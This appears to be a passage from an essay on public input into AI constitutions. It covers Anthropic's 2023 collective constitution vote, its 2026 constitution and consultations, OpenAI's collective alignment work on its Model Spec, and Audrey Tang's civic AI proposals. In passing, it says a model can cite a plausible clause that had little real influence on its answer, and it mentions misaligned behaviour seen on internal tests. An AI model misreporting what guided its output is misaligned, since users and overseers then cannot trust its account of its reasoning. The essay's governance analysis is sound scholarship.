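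Researchers could easily design a better test for that principle by asking both models obscure factual questions and counting how often each gave a confident wrong answer. Other principles are much harder to test. It isn't clear what would count as failing to choose the response that "most acts as humanity's helpers", and where two principles conflict, a model can't fully follow both. Huang and colleagues suggest new metrics, a wider range of scenarios and statistical methods for estimating how closely a model follows its principles. It would also help to ask the original participants, or a fresh sample, to compare the two models' answers without telling them which model wrote which.

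Anyone repeating the experiment today would also have to decide what kind of document to test. The 2023 models learned from short instructions, whereas Anthropic's 2026 constitution, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, explains at length the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude. Anthropic hopes that a model that understands those reasons will handle new situations better than one trained only on rules. Participants in the original experiment voted on single sentences and gave almost no reasons, so a public version of the newer kind of constitution would need another way to collect them.

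## Whether the public gained a say over Claude

The 2023 experiment gave its participants very different amounts of consultation, influence and binding authority. A company consults people when it asks for their views and considers the answers. People have influence when their answers change what the company does. They have binding authority only if the company must carry out their decision even when it disagrees, usually because a law or contract makes the decision enforceable.

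Participants had a great deal of influence over the Public model, which Anthropic built for research, because their statements supplied most of its constitution. They had much less influence over Claude, and no authority over either model. Anthropic alone decided whether to use any of the 75 principles beyond the Public model, although it had invited participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", which sounds like a chance to set rules for the product. Participants who wanted Claude to follow the list had nobody to appeal to. Anthropic and CIP had also chosen the question and the method.

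### What reached the product

At least one of the public's ideas reached Claude. Anthropic reported in *The Claude 3 Model Family*, its technical document for the models it announced in March 2024, that it had added a principle to Claude's constitution "to encourage respect for disability rights". Under this principle, Claude should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Anthropic credited Collective Constitutional AI for the principle and said most of the others were the ones it had published in May 2023.

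The public's influence was real, since Claude 3 was a commercial product, but narrow. About half of the ideas in the Public constitution already overlapped with Anthropic's list, so many participants would have found rules they liked in Claude's constitution anyway. Only rules that would otherwise have been missing are evidence of the public's influence, and the Claude 3 document identifies one.

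The disability principle was also easy to accept, since hardly anyone objects to making a chatbot accessible and the research model's bias scores had improved most noticeably on disability. A principle that Anthropic disliked, such as the public's request for answers "without filter", would have been a better test of the public's influence. Anthropic doesn't explain why it chose the disability principle over the others. It says that the addition resulted in "lower model stereotype bias", but it describes no comparison of Claude 3 with and without the principle, so other changes in training may have caused the reduction.

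Tang has used this case to argue for involving the public. In an undated remark on SayIt, the archive of Tang's transcripts, Tang bets that none of the people who drafted Anthropic's original constitution were "alternative-abled", and says the public's contribution drew attention to what they had missed. Tang is guessing about the drafters, and it is unclear whether disabled participants were behind the public's version, because the researchers did not break the votes down by demographic group. Tang's broader argument does not depend on the guess, because Anthropic's staff could have written such a rule at any time but added it only after a larger group had pointed out the gap.

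### How Anthropic wrote the 2026 constitution

On 21 January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document in which it explains its reasoning to Claude. The old list included the public's one known addition, and Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether the new document kept it.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail who wrote it. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, wrote most of the text. Joe Carlsmith wrote large parts of many sections and led the revision of the autumn 2025 draft. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, drafted much of the material on Claude's nature and helped gather outside comments. Several Claude models gave feedback and in many cases wrote first-draft text.

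The acknowledgements name sixteen outside commenters, including the philosopher Will MacAskill, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and two Catholic clergymen, Father Brendan McGuire and Bishop Paul Tighe. Tang, Huang and Siddarth are not on the list, though the acknowledgements include a caveat that it may be incomplete. Deep Ganguli, who helped lead the 2023 experiment, is listed among the Anthropic staff who gave feedback.

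These sixteen people may well have had more influence over Claude than the thousand Americans did, because they commented in detail on a text that Anthropic was about to use. But Anthropic chose them for what they know, and they don't represent the public.

Anthropic expects to keep asking for feedback from experts in law, philosophy, theology, psychology and other fields, and hopes an outside community will form to criticise documents like the constitution. Askell and colleagues would like to develop "more formal mechanisms" for finding out what Claude thinks of its constitution, but the announcement proposes none for finding out what the public thinks. According to an analysis by Lawfare, a site on law and national security, it is unclear for now what the constitution means for the average user, or for the average person anywhere.

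### Consultation since January 2026

Anthropic has since consulted many more people. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, describes dialogues with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hoped these dialogues might inform the constitution, the values it trains Claude to hold and the behaviours it tests.

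In one of these conversations, scholars of neuroscience and character formation discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience. This led Anthropic to experiment with giving Claude a tool it could call during a task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used the tool just before consequential actions, and misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. Anthropic has not yet worked out how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to call the tool. So a few scholars who met with the developers had an idea tested on Claude, which most of the 2023 participants could not claim.

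The meetings were also much less open than the 2023 vote. *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), a New York Times report republished by The Salt Lake Tribune, is based on interviews with Olah and 20 religious and philosophical thinkers. Anthropic required many participants to sign agreements not to reveal its unpublished research, and insisted that key parts of many conversations stay confidential. A company has legitimate reasons to protect unpublished work, and people may speak more freely in private, but confidentiality prevents outsiders from comparing what participants said with what came out of the meetings, as they can with the 2023 votes and the resulting constitution.

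The largest exercise was a study of nearly 81,000 Claude users, which Anthropic published in March 2026. They lived in 159 countries, according to Anthropic's Public Benefit Report (2026). The company asked how they used AI, what they hoped it would make possible and what they feared. The team responsible says on Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page that it turns its findings into changes to Claude's behaviour, so these users may have had some influence. But they did not vote on rules, and people who already use Claude and accept an invitation to talk about it are not a cross-section of the public.

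Anthropic does not appear to have repeated the 2023 vote. On its web page *Claude’s Constitution*, it introduces the current constitution as a description of "Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior".

### OpenAI's public input on its Model Spec

OpenAI has tried something similar with the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. Because participants judged specific answers instead of writing rules, this method avoids the American experiment's problem with vague principles.

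OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI points out that the ranking model had earlier learned from data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may be due to that training rather than to the Spec.

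Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) identifies tailored political content and erotica as the two areas where OpenAI did not adopt what participants wanted. OpenAI's reviewers had considered risks that participants were not asked to weigh, such as mass political persuasion. The company did not check with participants that its proposals matched what they meant.

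OpenAI's participants had no more authority than Anthropic's did. But OpenAI fed their views directly into its revision of the Model Spec, the document that governs its products, and published some of the changes it refused to make, which makes the participants' influence easier to judge. It also acknowledged that a heavily automated process may not provide enough legitimacy. In a later explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that it was still investing in collective alignment.

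### Tang's later position

In 2023 Tang presented the American experiment as a success. By November 2025 Tang was much more critical of AI companies. In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, Tang objected that a few companies choose the training data, set the objectives and decide by themselves what counts as aligned behaviour, while the people most affected have "almost no voice in shaping the outcomes".

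The essay does not mention the 2023 experiment, although it was the obvious example of a leading company consulting the public. In one section, Tang calls for a move "from 1% pilots to 99% adoption", which suggests that Tang still thinks the pilots worked and blames companies for not building on them. That would make the two positions consistent, but Tang would also be conceding that the public had gained little power by 2025.

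Tang's alternative begins with "attentiveness", meaning that people have real and continuing power to steer technology. It is the first of six practices in the 6-Pack of Care. Tang and Caroline Emmer De Albuquerque Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI developed this framework, which underlies their Civic AI project. A single vote in 2023, however well Anthropic ran it, would not give people that continuing power.

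Tang makes three main proposals:

- Developers should publish specifications that anyone can check, with a history of every change. A model could also cite the clause that guided an answer.
- Laws should let people take their data with them when they leave a service. Tang's example is Utah's Digital Choice Act, which covers social media, and similar proposals would extend the idea to AI.
- Communities should have assistants tuned to their own history, dialect and norms, and trained to give answers that people with opposing views find reasonable.

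Anthropic already carries out part of the first proposal. It publishes its constitution in full, lets anyone reuse the text and promises to report where Claude's behaviour departs from it. This helps outsiders notice when Anthropic breaks a promise, but gives them no power over what it promises. Citations would help less than Tang suggests, because a model can cite a plausible clause that had little influence on its answer. They would also be awkward because the constitution mostly explains how to weigh considerations against each other.

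The second proposal gives people a different kind of power. Customers who can easily switch to another assistant have some leverage over Anthropic, but this doesn't help people whose landlord or welfare office uses Claude, because they have no subscription to cancel.

At a Taipei event in August 2026, recorded in SayIt's *2026-08-29 Platform Originals* (2026), Tang discussed "reverse alignment", which means redesigning institutions and AI infrastructure so that communities can understand, question, modify, repair and leave the systems they use. In September, Tang told a Japanese broadcaster that every check on AI must be open and its results verifiable, according to SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026).

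### TAIDE and the scam assembly

The third proposal has a precedent in Taiwan. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, Tang, then still minister, told the non-profit's staff about two public workshops on generative AI in Taipei and Tainan. Tang said the ministry was using the transcripts "to constitutionally align TAIDE", Taiwan's publicly funded language model. When a visitor asked whether this meant "Anthropic-style", Tang answered, "The people's AI, right?"

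The transcripts could have supplied the reasons and hesitations missing from the American participants' votes and single sentences. But staff still had to read and summarise the recordings, which gave them the same kind of editorial power as the American researchers. It is unclear whether a finished version of TAIDE was trained on the transcripts.

Tang's favourite example of public power over technology concerns scam advertisements rather than the training of a model. In March 2024 Tang saw a fake video of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, giving investment advice in Mandarin. Advertisements like it were defrauding people across Taiwan. The government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers to ask what should be done. It then convened an assembly of 447 people, matched to the population by age, education, region and occupation, to discuss the problem in groups of ten.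 Tang writes in the essay for AI Frontiers that new laws had unanimous support in parliament within months, and that by 2025 "the scam ads were gone."

That last claim is hard to accept literally. Tang was the responsible minister when the assembly met, so Tang is judging Tang's own programme, and the essay gives no count of scam advertisements before or after. Even a large fall in their number would not show how much the assembly had contributed, since the laws might have passed without it and scammers can move to other channels.

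The Taiwanese assembly is still a useful contrast with the American experiment because its members met and argued, which the American participants never did. More importantly, the assembly reported to a state that could compel companies to act, although it could not make law itself. The American participants could not rewrite Claude's constitution, and they reported to Anthropic, the company whose product was in question and the only one that could put their rules into effect.

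Others now want assemblies to deal with AI more broadly. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Landemore (2026) argues that a citizens' assembly drawn from all of humanity, and independent of both AI companies and national governments, could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. Independence would protect the assembly from the pressures that shaped Anthropic's experiment, but it would lack the force of the Taiwanese assembly unless governments agreed to act on its conclusions. In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) introduces an October 2026 interview with Tang on the same subject by observing that polls give only broad indications of what people think of rival proposals for regulation. That is a good reason to prefer an assembly to a survey, but it doesn't settle who should have to follow the assembly's decisions.

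### Should a developer share control?

A developer has good reasons to keep the final say. It needs a consistent document, and a list of popular statements can contradict itself, as the Public constitution did. If Claude helps someone commit a crime, courts and customers will hold Anthropic responsible, not a thousand anonymous survey participants. Tang lists "value coherence" among the likely objections in the AI Frontiers essay, but the replies that follow address only misuse, competition and speed.

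Writing a coherent document and deciding what it should aim for are separate jobs. Members of the public could settle a difficult trade-off, such as how readily Claude should help with political persuasion, and Anthropic's staff could then write the text. The company could keep a veto for dangerous cases if it had to explain each use publicly. This resembles Tang's earlier advice that OpenAI commit in advance to answering the most widely supported statements. The public would not have binding authority, but it would have more say than Anthropic gave it in 2023.

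Critics of companies have the opposite worry, that public input makes a company look democratic while it gives up nothing. The experiment gives this worry some support. Anthropic called the constitution "publicly-designed" in a policy memo, and the only public principle it is known to have added to Claude was one it had little reason to refuse. But a company interested only in appearances would have had little reason to publish the raw votes, the rejected statements and a research paper that lists the method's weaknesses. These let critics see how little of the public's input reached Claude. The suspicion is harder to answer when a company consults people privately, because outsiders never learn what advice it turned down.

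Community models can inherit problems from the models they are built on. The TAIDE team built its first public models on Meta's Llama models, so Meta's choices about training data came with them. Tuning can change how a model answers, but it cannot easily supply knowledge of a language or culture that the original developer neglected. Still, a community that can download a model has a copy that the developer cannot quietly change, and it can move to a better base model later. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so Claude's users have neither option.

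A local model can also be worse than a global one for people who are outnumbered locally. A religious community might tune its assistant to discourage members from leaving, or a town might tune one to repeat its prejudices about a minority. To address this, Tang proposes rewarding responses that people with opposing views find reasonable, and having representative citizen bodies oversee the system. Like Polis's scoring, the reward protects only minorities whose disagreement shows up in the data, and people who are afraid of their neighbours may not express it. Those people would need to be able to use a different assistant without the community's permission.
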